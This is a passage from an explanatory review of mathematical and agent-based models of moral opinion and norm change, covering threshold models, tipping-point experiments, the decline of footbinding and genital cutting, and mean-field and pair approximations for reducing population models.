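In a later model, agents also learn whom to distrust. An agent that unexpectedly disagrees with a trusted source changes either its opinion or its trust, whichever it is less sure of. Alves and Caticha (2021) find in *Homo Entropicus, the emotional agent and societies of Neural Networks* that when such agents discuss few issues, they split into mutually distrustful camps before their opinions divide. When they discuss many issues, their opinions divide first.

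Alves and Caticha also compared groups of three agents with three-judge panels on the US Courts of Appeals, using voting records from 15 areas of law. Real judges vote differently depending on who else is on the panel. For example, a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes more liberally than a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. The agents reproduced the overall pattern best when they began with confident trust in colleagues from the other party. They also needed a shared understanding of the law and a party bias. This comparison is more demanding than the one with questionnaires, because the data show how the same kind of person behaves with different colleagues. But judges on a panel may adjust their votes without changing their principles.

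The group has since moved further from moral questions. In *Legislative Rebellions and Impeachments in a Neural Network Society*, Neirotti and Caticha (2023) use similar agents to model the removal of presidents in Brazil.

### Do moral weights change as the model predicts?

A model with enough adjustable numbers can often reproduce a single snapshot of a population, but predicting how the population will change is harder. Among other predictions, Vicente and colleagues propose that liberal groups adapt faster when the topics of debate change. In their simulations, they abruptly replaced the Zeitgeist and measured how long agents took to settle again. The agents that settled fastest had a δ of about 0.20 to 0.35, the range the researchers had matched to liberals and the very liberal. They did not test this prediction on real groups, and the simulation's time steps do not correspond to any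 number of months or years.

They also predict that an external threat, by raising peer pressure, will bring people's moral weights closer to the Zeitgeist and to one another. *Boosting belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compares surveys taken about six weeks before and one month after the London bombings of July 2005, with 2,031 respondents in total. After the attacks, people put more emphasis on loyalty and less on fairness, and the changes were larger among liberals. Liberals normally rate fairness well above loyalty, so both changes would make their weights more even, as the model predicts. But the arrival of COVID-19 left Americans' moral foundations unchanged, according to *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans’ Endorsement*.

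Moral views also shift slightly within a year. Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller (2024), in *Do moral values change with the seasons?*, analysed 232,975 American questionnaires from 2011 to 2020. Support for loyalty, authority and purity peaked each spring and autumn and dipped each summer and winter, in every year except 2019. Anxiety followed a similar cycle and partly explained the pattern. This fits the prediction about threat, but anxiety could also affect people directly, without pressure from their neighbours. Caticha and colleagues themselves cite research in which people became more conservative under threat without any social interaction.

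People may learn their moral weights from politics rather than from everyday moral disagreement. *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019) reports on repeated surveys of the same Americans and Australians. Political ideology predicted people's later moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted later ideology, according to Penn State's *political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals*, and political attitudes were also more stable. If so, the weights are still learned, but perhaps more from a party or its leaders than from neighbours.

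Learned weights could help explain the fall in American acceptance of same-sex relationships since 2022, which the equations of moral argument theory rule out. If Americans had come to feel more threatened and given more weight to authority and purity, they would judge more acts wrong. But unless somebody measures peer pressure separately, a modeller could explain any rise or fall in these concerns by assuming more or less of it. Caticha and Vicente list measuring it as an open problem. A proper test would follow people and their friends over several years, estimate δ and α from the first few surveys, and predict each person's moral weights in the next one.

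## Why do moral norms sometimes change suddenly?

For about a thousand years, most Chinese women endured footbinding, and then the practice largely ended within a single generation, as Gavrilets (2020) recounts in *The dynamics of injunctive social norms*. Moral argument theory doesn't explain this pattern well, because it predicts that the log odds of a view will change at a nearly steady rate. Other models produce long stability followed by rapid change by assuming that people look at what others do or seem to approve of before they act. In these models, a norm can collapse even if hardly anyone has changed their private opinion of it.

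### Waiting for others to act

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, which is the share of a group that must act before that person will. In his main example, 100 people stand in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

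If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

The general rule is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As their standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100, because enough people now have low thresholds to set off everyone else.

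Friendships can also change the outcome. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not join a crowd in which 48 of 100 people are rioting. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the rioters, and friends count double, the person perceives a share of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in his simulations was a single rioter, because people no longer responded equally to everyone.

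Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let agents occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of 3%. They drew thresholds for groups of 100 from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. Without errors, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. With errors, all of them did within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually acted early and prompted others to join. Groups of ten remained hard to predict. Errors could also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

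### Hiding one's view

Thresholds matter for moral opinion when people are deciding whether to say what they think. Suppose there are two villages of 100 people each, where everyone privately believes a local custom is wrong. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must condemn the custom openly before they will. In the first village, the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, so each person who speaks prompts the next, until everyone has condemned the custom. The second village is the same except that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, so one person speaks and the rest stay quiet.

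The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view other than one's own under social pressure. He used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe fell so unexpectedly in 1989. Citizens who hid their discontent also hid it from one another, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how little support the governments had. Once a few people protested, others who were willing to join a small protest did so, and each new group made it safer for the next.

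Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for situations in which most people privately reject a norm but believe that others accept it. *A Psychologically-Motivated Model of Opinion Change with Applications to American Politics* (Duggins, 2017) cites two American examples: white people who misjudged how many other whites supported racial segregation, and college students whose public support for drinking did not match their private behaviour. People may also punish others for breaking a norm that they themselves dislike, which the review *Modelling social norms* calls false enforcement. An onlooker would naturally take the punishment as a sign that the punisher believes in the norm.

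### A norm held up by expected disapproval

Gavrilets models injunctive norms, which are behaviours that people expect of one another and whose violation they disapprove of. A person follows the norm if

v > b − κp

where v is how much the person values following the norm for its own sake, b is what they would gain by breaking it, p is the share of people they believe follow it, and κ is how much disapproval from everybody would hurt. If people differ only in v, the share who comply in the next round is p′ = 1 − F(b − κp), where F(x) is the share of people whose v is below x.

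For example, suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, b is 1 and κ is 1.2. Nobody values the norm enough to follow it if no one else does. But if 60% of people already comply, the expected disapproval for breaking the norm is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. The 65% of people whose v is above 0.28 then comply, and in the following rounds compliance rises to about 73%, 84% and 100%. If only 40% comply at the start, compliance falls to 35%, 28%, 16% and then zero. The tipping point is 50%, or (b − 0.8)/(κ − 0.8) in general, so stronger disapproval lowers it and a larger gain from breaking the norm raises it.

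People's values are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs. This is a simple form of path dependence, which matters for extrapolated values too ("Would extrapolated moral views converge, and should the result carry authority?"). A mistaken belief can have the same effect as a different starting point. If 40% of people comply but everyone believes 60% do, compliance rises to 65% in the next round and the norm takes hold.

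With a more realistic distribution of values, Gavrilets finds that nearly everyone can follow a norm that people value at only 0.4 on average, while almost no one may follow a norm they value at 0.9. If people can also punish violators at some loss to themselves, the same population may have up to four stable outcomes. The model covers periods short enough for values to stay roughly constant, so it describes how behaviour changes but not how moral views form.

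### How large a minority is enough?

Other models include a committed minority, whose members keep to a new behaviour whatever anyone else does. In one simulation, this minority had to reach 10% of the population to change the norm, while studies of women in corporate leadership suggested a threshold of 30% or even 40%.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who persistently used a different one.

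In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the others ended up using the new name. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, a majority of the others adopted it in every group. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others did so. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

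These results fit a model in which people choose the name that would have served them best in their last dozen or so encounters. In this model, the tipping point for large populations is 24.3%. It is lower when people have shorter memories, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. A minority's behaviour may matter as much as its size. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* models agents who always oppose the status quo. These agents help a population leave a bad norm, and also return to it if circumstances change. The population needs only about half as many of them as it would need of agents who ignore social pressure.

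### Why groups keep a norm they dislike

The confederates in that experiment were told to hold out. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied whether ordinary participants would start a change themselves. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The students' payoffs then switched one by one, until everyone would have earned more from green. If two partners chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

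In their model, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour and p is now the largest possible penalty. If the benefit is 14% of the penalty, 43% of the group has to switch before everyone else is better off following. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the tipping point falls to 30%.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
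|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | about 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Baseline with information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with a reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
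| Baseline with instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why the baseline groups stayed with blue, because all the students knew how quickly preferences were switching. They stayed because each expected the others to stay. The students could have worked out most of what they learned about preferences from the poll, but the poll also gave them a shared moment at which to expect change. Seeing others' choices instantly may have discouraged students from trying to abandon blue, because they could see how few others had done so. When the students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially after losing money in a mismatch. This helped preserve a norm that was costing them all.

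A delay can also keep an unpopular norm in place. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups were less likely to abandon such a norm if the change took effect only some time after people backed it. Letting participants talk helped them choose better norms, but not reliably when the future was uncertain.

All these experiments test coordination and payoffs more directly than moral conviction. Naming a face isn't a moral question, and the students in San Diego preferred green because the researchers paid them more for it. Moral conviction can lead someone to oppose a custom alone, despite serious consequences, because they believe it injures children, or to keep it after everyone else has stopped because they believe God requires it. Gavrilets mentions the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction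 between social norms, which people want to follow only if others do, and moral rules, which they want to follow regardless. Threshold models fit social norms better. But the distinction isn't sharp, since some people in the video-call experiment described earlier gave different answers to moral dilemmas after hearing four strangers disagree.

### Footbinding and female genital cutting

The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that footbinding and female genital cutting were conventions that parents followed so that their daughters could marry, and that no family could safely stop alone. Chinese reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledges created a group in which unbound daughters could find husbands. Reformers also taught the health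 benefits of natural feet and told people that the custom was costing China respect abroad, so the pledges may not fully explain why footbinding ended.

Aid agencies adopted a similar policy against genital cutting. They gathered families who were willing to stop and had them say so publicly, hoping that the rest would follow once enough families had done so. If the theory is right, we would expect either nearly all or almost none of the families in a community to cut their daughters.

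Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in Sudan in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Families there put henna on a girl's feet to show that she has been cut, so the researchers could estimate cutting rates from the feet of girls starting school. Across 45 communities, the rates ranged from low to high with no gap in the middle. Efferson told Quartz, in *We don’t really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters*, that cutting and non-cutting families live "right next to each other". Vogt warned in a University of Zurich report that a public declaration might simply bring together families already inclined to stop, without persuading the others.

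This is strong evidence against a single tipping point at which whole communities switch, but weaker evidence against thresholds in general. In Gavrilets's equations, a community can settle at an intermediate rate when families differ widely in how much they value cutting and how much they mind disapproval. The test also assumes that neighbours belong to the same marriage market. If two groups in one village seldom intermarry, each could have its own convention, and the village as a whole would still have an intermediate rate.

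The dispute affects which families to try to persuade. In Gavrilets's model, persuading the families least attached to a norm has almost no effect on everyone else. Persuading the most attached families has a large effect, but they are the hardest to persuade. Efferson and two colleagues later concluded that targeting a representative sample of families is safer than targeting the most willing ones.

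### Hidden dissent in an agent-based model

Duggins modeled ordinary conversations in which people can hide their true opinions. Each agent has a true opinion from 0 to 100 and a circle of acquaintances. An agent starts a discussion by stating its true opinion. The others then speak in turn, and most of them shift their stated opinions toward the average of those they have heard, although some exaggerate their differences to stand out. The agent that started the discussion then revises its true opinion based on what the others said, since it can't know what they think.

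Agents with extreme opinions can be more committed to them, which makes them harder to persuade and less willing to adjust what they say toward the average. Suppose an agent's true opinion is 80, the average so far is 50 and its conformity is 0.5. The agent says 66 if its commitment setting is low (0.1) and 76 if it is high (5). Agents move away from opinions too far from their own, so an intolerant listener at 20 would move toward a speaker who said 66 but away from one who said 76.

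In one simulation, Duggins gave the agents little commitment and widely varying conformity. Most opinions moved toward the centre, but a few agents kept extreme views. Both centrists and extremists then voiced moderate opinions, so the agents heard a different range of views from the one they held. The population drifted slowly toward the extreme for thousands of rounds, until the extremists abruptly converted and opinion turned back toward consensus. Duggins examined single runs like this one to show what could happen, and did not measure how often it happens.

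To compare the model with real opinions, Duggins used a survey in which Americans chose among seven positions on each of 12 political issues, and searched for settings that made the agents' expressed opinions match the responses. The fit was good for gun control and poorer for abortion and immigration. With other settings, the model also reproduced how Americans' political views gradually spread apart between 1994 and 2014, as recorded by Pew Research Center. Duggins calls these results an existence proof that the model can produce realistic patterns, and does not claim that it can forecast opinion. Neither survey measured the gap between private and expressed views, so the fit doesn't show that hidden dissent in the model resembles hidden dissent in the United States.

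### What a survey of stated views can miss

In these models, the outcome depends on how many people are waiting to act and how many others each is waiting for. A survey that asks whether a custom is wrong does not measure this, and it will also overstate support for the custom if respondents hide their views. Making the survey anonymous may solve the second problem, but it would not show which one of the two villages would turn against the custom in public, because all 200 people would privately give the same answer.

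A more useful survey would also include questions about what people think their neighbours believe, and how many others would have to speak out before they would do so themselves. The answers might be unreliable, because few people have had a chance to learn their own thresholds. Near a tipping point, a sample could also miss the few people who decide the outcome, a problem that "How small can a model be and still stand in for a whole population?" discusses.

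The same uncertainty applies to the recent fall in the share of Americans who tell Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. Some people may have changed their minds, which would count against moral argument theory. Others may have disapproved all along and become more willing to say so. In that case, acceptance in 2022 was lower than the polls suggested, and some of the earlier rise may have been a change in what people were willing to say.

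## How small can a model be and still stand in for a whole population?

A model that tracks every person separately quickly becomes too big to solve. If each of 100 people either accepts or rejects a custom, there are 2^100 possible combinations of views, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the modeller records only how many people accept it, there are 101 possibilities. Shrinking a model always discards information, but this does no harm if that information doesn't affect what happens next.

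### Sorting people into types

Banisch and Lima (2012), in *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks*, worked out when this condition holds for the voter model, in which people copy one acquaintance at a time. Suppose two of the three villagers Lena, Omar and Ruth accept a custom. If all three talk to one another equally often, the chance that the third soon accepts it doesn't depend on who the third is. But if Omar and Ruth never talk to each other, the number of supporters is not enough to predict what happens. Lena would hear from two supporters if she were the one rejecting the custom, while Omar in her place would hear only from Lena and be half as likely to change his mind in the next meeting.

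A single count of supporters is therefore exact only if everyone mixes uniformly. Banisch and Lima also modeled two villages of 50 people each, where any two people from different villages interact only a hundredth as often as two from the same village. In each case, half of the 100 people accept the custom at the start.

| Starting position | Average number of meetings until everyone agrees |
|---|---|
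| All 100 people mix freely | 6,880 |
| Two villages, 25 supporters in each | 9,437 |
| Two villages, all 50 supporters in one | 11,921 |

A national poll would show 50% in all three cases. Two counts, one for each village, make the reduced model exact again, with 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible states. This works because people within a village are interchangeable. If 100 people stood in a ring and talked only to their immediate neighbours, almost nobody would be interchangeable, and an exact model would still need about 10^28 states.

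A modeller who knows only the total can partly make up for the missing village counts by looking at how the total has changed. *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading* (2020) simulates 5,000 agents in two clusters and finds that adding past totals to the prediction significantly reduces the error. The same total can rise or fall depending on how supporters are divided between the clusters, so its recent changes give clues about the division.

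Modellers can also lump views together. If people copy one another at random, a modeller can follow one moral view and treat all the others as a single alternative without losing accuracy, according to *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* (2011). But this depends on people being open to every view. If those who think cohabitation is "never wrong" ignore anyone who thinks it is "always wrong", while those in the middle listen to both, the modeller can't merge the first group with the middle.

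Tracking the exact number of supporters in each group becomes impractical with more than a few groups. Ten groups of 100 people each have about 10^20 possible combinations of supporter counts, so modellers usually follow the average share of supporters in each group and ignore random variation.

### From a copying rule to an equation

The simplest equation of this kind treats the whole population as one group. Czaplicka, Charalambous and colleagues (2022), in *Biased-voter model*, derive it from a copying rule with a small bias. At each step, the model picks one person at random and then a second person whom the first may copy. If the two disagree, an unbiased person copies the other with probability 1/2. A fraction γ of the population is biased toward accepting the custom and copies a supporter with probability (1 + v)/2 and an opponent with probability (1 − v)/2, where v is the strength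 of the bias.

Let σ be the share of people who accept the custom. Support grows by one person if the first person is an opponent, the second is a supporter and the first copies the second. The probability of this is

(1 − σ) × σ × (1 + γv)/2

The probability that support shrinks by one person is

σ × (1 − σ) × (1 − γv)/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives γvσ(1 − σ). If a round has as many steps as there are people, so that each person gets one turn on average, the share changes at the rate

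dσ/dt = γvσ(1 − σ)

This is a mean-field approximation because it assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to meet a supporter, and it also ignores chance. Dividing both sides by σ(1 − σ) shows that the log odds of acceptance rise by γv each round, which resembles the steady rise that moral argument theory predicts. If 10% of people lean toward acceptance with a bias of 0.1, γv is 0.01, and support rises from 50% to 73% after 100 rounds and 95% after 300.

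In the equation, even a tiny bias eventually brings everyone to accept the custom. In a finite population of N people, the opposite can happen. Czaplicka and colleagues calculate the probability that the favoured view takes over as approximately

(1 − e^(−2γvNσ)) / (1 − e^(−2γvN))

where σ is now the starting share. With 1,000 people, half of them supporters, and γv at 0.001, this is 73%. In the other 27% of cases, everyone ends up rejecting the custom. The researchers' simulations of 1,000 fully mixed agents agreed closely with the formula. If only 10% of the people accept the custom at the start, the probability falls to 21%, though that is still about twice what it would be without any bias.

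In a country of a million evenly divided people, the same bias makes the favoured view practically certain to win. The equation is therefore a good guide to large populations once a view is common, but not while few people hold it. If one person in a large country starts to accept the custom, the chance that it ever takes over is only about 0.2%, because that person may well change their mind before persuading anybody. With 1,000 initial supporters, the chance is about 86%, however large the country is.

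Random changes of mind can also make small communities behave differently from large ones. Starnini and colleagues discuss a model in which people copy one another but occasionally switch views spontaneously. The equation for an infinite population predicts an even split. In a finite population, the outcome depends on the rate of spontaneous switching multiplied by the number of people. At a rate of 0.01, a village of 50 will usually be close to unanimous, first for one view and later perhaps for the other, while a town of 5,000 will stay near an even split. The infinite-population equation would therefore predict widespread disagreement in villages where there is usually almost none.

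### Keeping some of the network

People who influence one another tend to agree, so a supporter is more likely than an opponent to have friends who are supporters. The pair approximation accounts for this by also tracking the share of friendships that connect people who disagree.

In an evenly divided population, the mean-field equation implies that half of all friendships connect people who disagree. Czaplicka and colleagues find that if friendships are random and the bias is small, the true share is one half multiplied by (μ − 2)/(μ − 1), where μ is the average number of friends. With five friends each, only 37.5% of friendships connect people who disagree. Opinion can change only through such friendships, so it moves at three quarters of the speed that the mean-field equation predicts. With 50 friends each, it moves at 98% of that speed.

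The pair approximation is an example of a general technique called moment closure. To calculate how the share of supporters changes, a modeller must know how many pairs of friends disagree. To calculate how the number of such pairs changes, they must also know about groups of three, because a third person may persuade one of the two. Groups of three depend on groups of four, and so on. The modeller has to stop somewhere and estimate the larger groups from the smaller ones. The mean-field approximation estimates pairs from individuals, and the pair approximation estimates groups of three from pairs.

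Starnini and colleagues compare several versions, which differ in how much they record about each person's contacts. If nobody has more than 150 contacts, the number of quantities to track is as follows:

| Method | What the modeller tracks | Number of quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate master equations | How many people hold each view, by number of contacts and number of contacts who accept the custom | 22,952 |
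| Detailed pair approximation | Share of supporters for each number of contacts, and how likely their contacts are to agree | 451 |
| Detailed mean-field approximation | Share of supporters for each number of contacts | 151 |
| Simple pair approximation | Share of supporters, and share of friendships that connect people who disagree | 2 |
| Simple mean-field approximation | Share of supporters | 1 |

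None of these numbers grows with the population, so the equations are as easy to solve for a country as for a village. But all the methods neglect some of the ways friends' views depend on one another. The pair approximation assumes that a person's friends are independent, which is wrong if they are friends with each other.

How accurate an approximation is depends on the network. In *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks*, Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues (2010) compared approximations with simulations on 21 real networks. They also built an artificial network to isolate the effect of triangles. Everyone in it had three contacts, two of whom also knew each other. For the voter model, both the mean-field and the pair approximation misjudged how long disagreement would last. When they rewired the links at random, which removed nearly all the triangles, the pair approximation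 became accurate but the mean-field one did not.

On the real networks, the mean-field approximation was often more accurate than its assumptions suggest. Its accuracy depended less on how many contacts people had than on how many contacts *their contacts* had. If your contacts each have hundreds of contacts, you barely affect any of them, so a modeller can ignore their reactions to you with little loss of accuracy. Gleeson and colleagues tested this rule mainly with a model of spreading infection, and the rule may be less reliable for moral views.

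Abramiuk-Szurlej and Sznajd-Weron (2025), in *Pair Approximation Meets Reality*, tested the pair approximation on networks of real organisations. In their model, people either decide independently whether to adopt something new or follow a small group of contacts if that group is unanimous. The approximation agreed well with simulations on some networks, including small ones, although they had expected it to fail where many of a person's contacts knew one another. *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) also reports that a pair approximation followed simulations more closely than a simpler approximation did. The simpler one improved as the average number of contacts rose.

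For moral views, the choice of method depends on whom people listen to. Abramiuk-Szurlej and Sznajd-Weron cite research suggesting that a person has about 5 very close relationships and about 150 in total. If moral influence passes mainly through the closest five, who are often relatives and know one another, even the pair approximation may be inaccurate. If it passes through all 150, a mean-field equation could be adequate.

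### Influential people and committed groups

An average can also hide a few people with unusual influence. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (Redner, 2017) describes an extreme case, a network in which everyone is connected only to one central person. If that person alone holds a view, the view has a 50% chance of spreading to everyone, however many others there are.

In the unbiased voter model, each person's effect on the final outcome is proportional to their number of contacts. Suppose 10 people in a town of 1,000 have 500 contacts each and the other 990 have 10 each. The ten are 1% of the town but have about a third of all the contacts. If they are the only ones who accept a custom, the chance that everyone eventually accepts it is 34%, but a modeller who gave everyone equal weight would calculate 1%. A modeller who knows how many contacts each person has can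 get the right answer by weighting each person's view by that number. Moral influence is harder to measure than contacts, since a priest with 50 parishioners may sway them more than a celebrity sways 50 of their followers.

A committed group can have more effect if its members are more connected to one another. Czaplicka and colleagues simulated networks in which biased people had more links with one another and unbiased people had fewer among themselves, while the average number of links stayed the same. The favoured view then won more often and more quickly. A mean-field equation would not capture this, because the size of the group and the strength of its bias were unchanged.

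Where people live matters even more if there is a tipping point. Suppose a custom collapses in any town where committed opponents reach 25% of the population, the approximate figure in the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues. If 5% of a country's people are committed opponents, spread evenly, the custom survives everywhere. If they are instead spread evenly across only a fifth of the country's equally sized towns, they make up 25% of each of those towns and can end the custom there. The collapse may then spread from town to town in a way that no one could predict from a national average.

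One solution, if the modeller knows which groups matter, is to describe the chance of contact within and between groups instead of individual links. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) tests this on a population divided into groups of 10% and 90%. The chance that two people are linked is 0.5 within the smaller group, 0.1 within the larger one and 0.2 between the groups. Opinions split into two clusters in both the full network and the simplified version, and the two versions differed less as the network grew.

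### Following the whole range of opinion

The shares of supporters and opponents don't measure how strongly people feel. A modeller who wants to know that can instead write an equation for the distribution of opinion, which is the number of people at each point on a scale.

Cicala, Jiang and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Model of Opinion Dynamics with Application to Vaccine Denial*, start with one person whose opinion x moves at a speed g(x). Experts and contrarian influencers pull the person toward their own positions, more weakly if those positions are far away, and a mild general tendency pulls everyone toward the middle. If u(x, t) is the density of people with opinion x at time t, then

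∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² − ∂(gu)/∂x

The last term moves people along the scale in the direction of the pull. The term with D spreads them out through random changes in opinion. Physicists call this a Fokker–Planck equation. If the only pull is toward the middle, with g(x) = −ax, opinions settle into a bell curve with variance D/a. Experts and influencers can add more peaks at points where the pulls balance.

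Cicala and colleagues prove that if the pulls stay constant, the population always ends in the same distribution, wherever it starts. This makes forecasting easier, but it depends on a large omission, since ordinary people in the model never influence one another. The researchers argue that it matters little in practice whether people get an opinion from a neighbour or from the influencer the neighbour follows. This might be reasonable for vaccination. It would be wrong for a custom such as footbinding if, as Mackie argued, each family's choice depended on what other families did. In that case, the starting point would matter a great deal. The researchers also had no data on how influence weakens with distance, so they assumed a bell-shaped curve.

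Equations of this type require far more computation when people have opinions on several issues. If each opinion scale has 100 steps, a computer needs to track 100 numbers for one issue and 10 billion for five. *Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* (2026) puts the practical limit at around three dimensions and suggests modelling only a few of the most important variables.

### Reducing many moral questions to a few

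Moral foundations theory offers one way to make that selection. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his coworkers developed the theory and condensed each person's answers to 30 questions into five scores, one for each foundation. To check what this had lost, Vicente and colleagues measured how far apart respondents were, first using the 30 answers and then using the five scores. Both times, people fell roughly along a line related to their political position, so the five scores had preserved the main political difference.

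The five scores may still leave out information that a modeller of moral change needs. Two people can have the same purity score because one objects strongly to unusual sexual behaviour and mildly to disgusting food, while the other has the opposite reactions. A debate about sexual morality would affect them differently, but the reduced model would treat them as identical. Differences that matter little today may also become important later. For example, none of the five scores measures how much people care about animals, so the model could not predict a change in views on farming unless those views happened to follow one of the concerns it does measure.

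The dimensions that best describe people's current answers are therefore not always the ones that best predict how those answers will change. A modeller can test for this by checking whether, among people with the same five scores, the original answers still help to predict how their answers later change. If they do, the five scores leave out information the model needs.

### Simulating a random sample

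A modeller can simulate a small number of people in detail instead of replacing them with averages. Pollsters rely on the same idea. If a simple random sample of n people contains a share p who accept a custom, the standard error, or typical error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, it is about 1.6 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples will be within about 3 points of the true share. The size of the population hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample, so these figures apply to a country of one million or one billion.

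A small sample can estimate a population's current average view, but it may not be enough near a tipping point. Suppose a norm changes if at least 25% of people support an alternative, and the true share is 24%. The standard error for a sample of 1,000 is 1.35 points, so almost a quarter of such samples will show support at 25% or above, wrongly suggesting that the norm will change. To reduce the standard error to 0.25 points, which puts the true share four standard errors below the threshold, the modeller needs about 29,000 people. That precision is useful only if the threshold really is 25%, and nobody knows a real society's threshold that precisely. A larger sample also doesn't correct the bias that arises if people with one view are less willing to take part.

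Rare groups are easy to miss. If one person in 10,000 is a committed campaigner, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The modeller can deliberately include more campaigners and give each less weight when calculating averages, but only after realising that they matter.

A random sample also breaks up the social network. In a country of 50 million adults who each know 150 others, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only one or two pairs of people who know each other. To simulate conversations within the sample, the modeller has to invent the friendships. One way is to match people by age, religion and education, but this can't reproduce a real village or congregation.

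The small population may also behave differently from the large one it represents. In the copying model above, the view favoured by a bias of 0.001 failed to prevail in 27% of evenly divided populations of 1,000, but it would practically never fail in a country of millions. Averaging many runs doesn't solve this, because the average would be 73% acceptance when the country would reach 100%. The modeller should repeat the simulation with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents to check whether the result depends on population size.

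Programming choices that seem minor can have similar effects. Suppose two people disagree and each copies the other. They agree after the first step if they update one at a time, but if both update at once, they swap views and still disagree. Starnini and colleagues warn that the two methods can lead to different outcomes even when the rules are otherwise identical.

### Fitting a model to data

A reduced model still has unknown numbers, such as the strength of a bias or the threshold at which opinions differ too much for people to listen to each other. Researchers usually estimate these numbers by finding the values that make the observed opinions most probable. This is fairly easy for DeGroot's averaging model, because its equations are linear. It is harder for bounded-confidence models, because a tiny change in the threshold can connect or separate two people. Researchers therefore replace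 the sharp threshold with a smooth one while they search for the best value.

The data may not contain enough information to determine how small a model can be. A model of 1,000 people has 999,000 possible influence weights between them. If each person answers one question in ten annual surveys, the modeller has only 10,000 answers. Many different sets of weights could reproduce those answers perfectly, so the modeller has to add assumptions, for instance that everyone of the same age and religion has the same weights.

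Even a model with two unknown numbers can have this problem. The copying equation depends only on the product γv, so a population in which 10% of people have a bias of 0.1 produces exactly the same curve as one in which everyone has a bias of 0.01. A parameter is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value, and here only the product is identifiable. The difference would matter if the biased people emigrated, because the first population would keep 90% of its members and the trend would stop, while the second would lose everyone. The model by Vicente and colleagues has the same problem with peer pressure. It matched the questionnaires about equally well with 22 contacts and a pressure of 8 from each as with 89 contacts and a pressure of 1.98 from each, so estimating the pressure requires a separate count of the contacts.

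Different rules can also fit the same data. If each person reconsiders once a year, the copying equation with γv set to 0.031 exactly reproduces the rise in British acceptance of cohabitation between 1994 and 2022. But most of that rise came from generational turnover, which the equation leaves out.

Researchers can detect this mistake by breaking answers down by birth year, but not from national totals alone. Starnini and colleagues note that opinion data are still scarce compared with the number of models, and that causal evidence could help researchers choose between competing mechanisms.

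### Testing the reduced model

The first test is to hide some of the data. A modeller can estimate the unknown numbers from surveys up to 2010 and predict the later results, as Strimling and colleagues did for American opinion in 2018. The prediction should beat simple alternatives, such as no change or a continuation of the earlier trend. The test is harder if the hidden years include a reversal, because almost any model can predict that a steady rise will continue. There are no surveys of extrapolated values to hide, so this test can't directly confirm an estimate of them.

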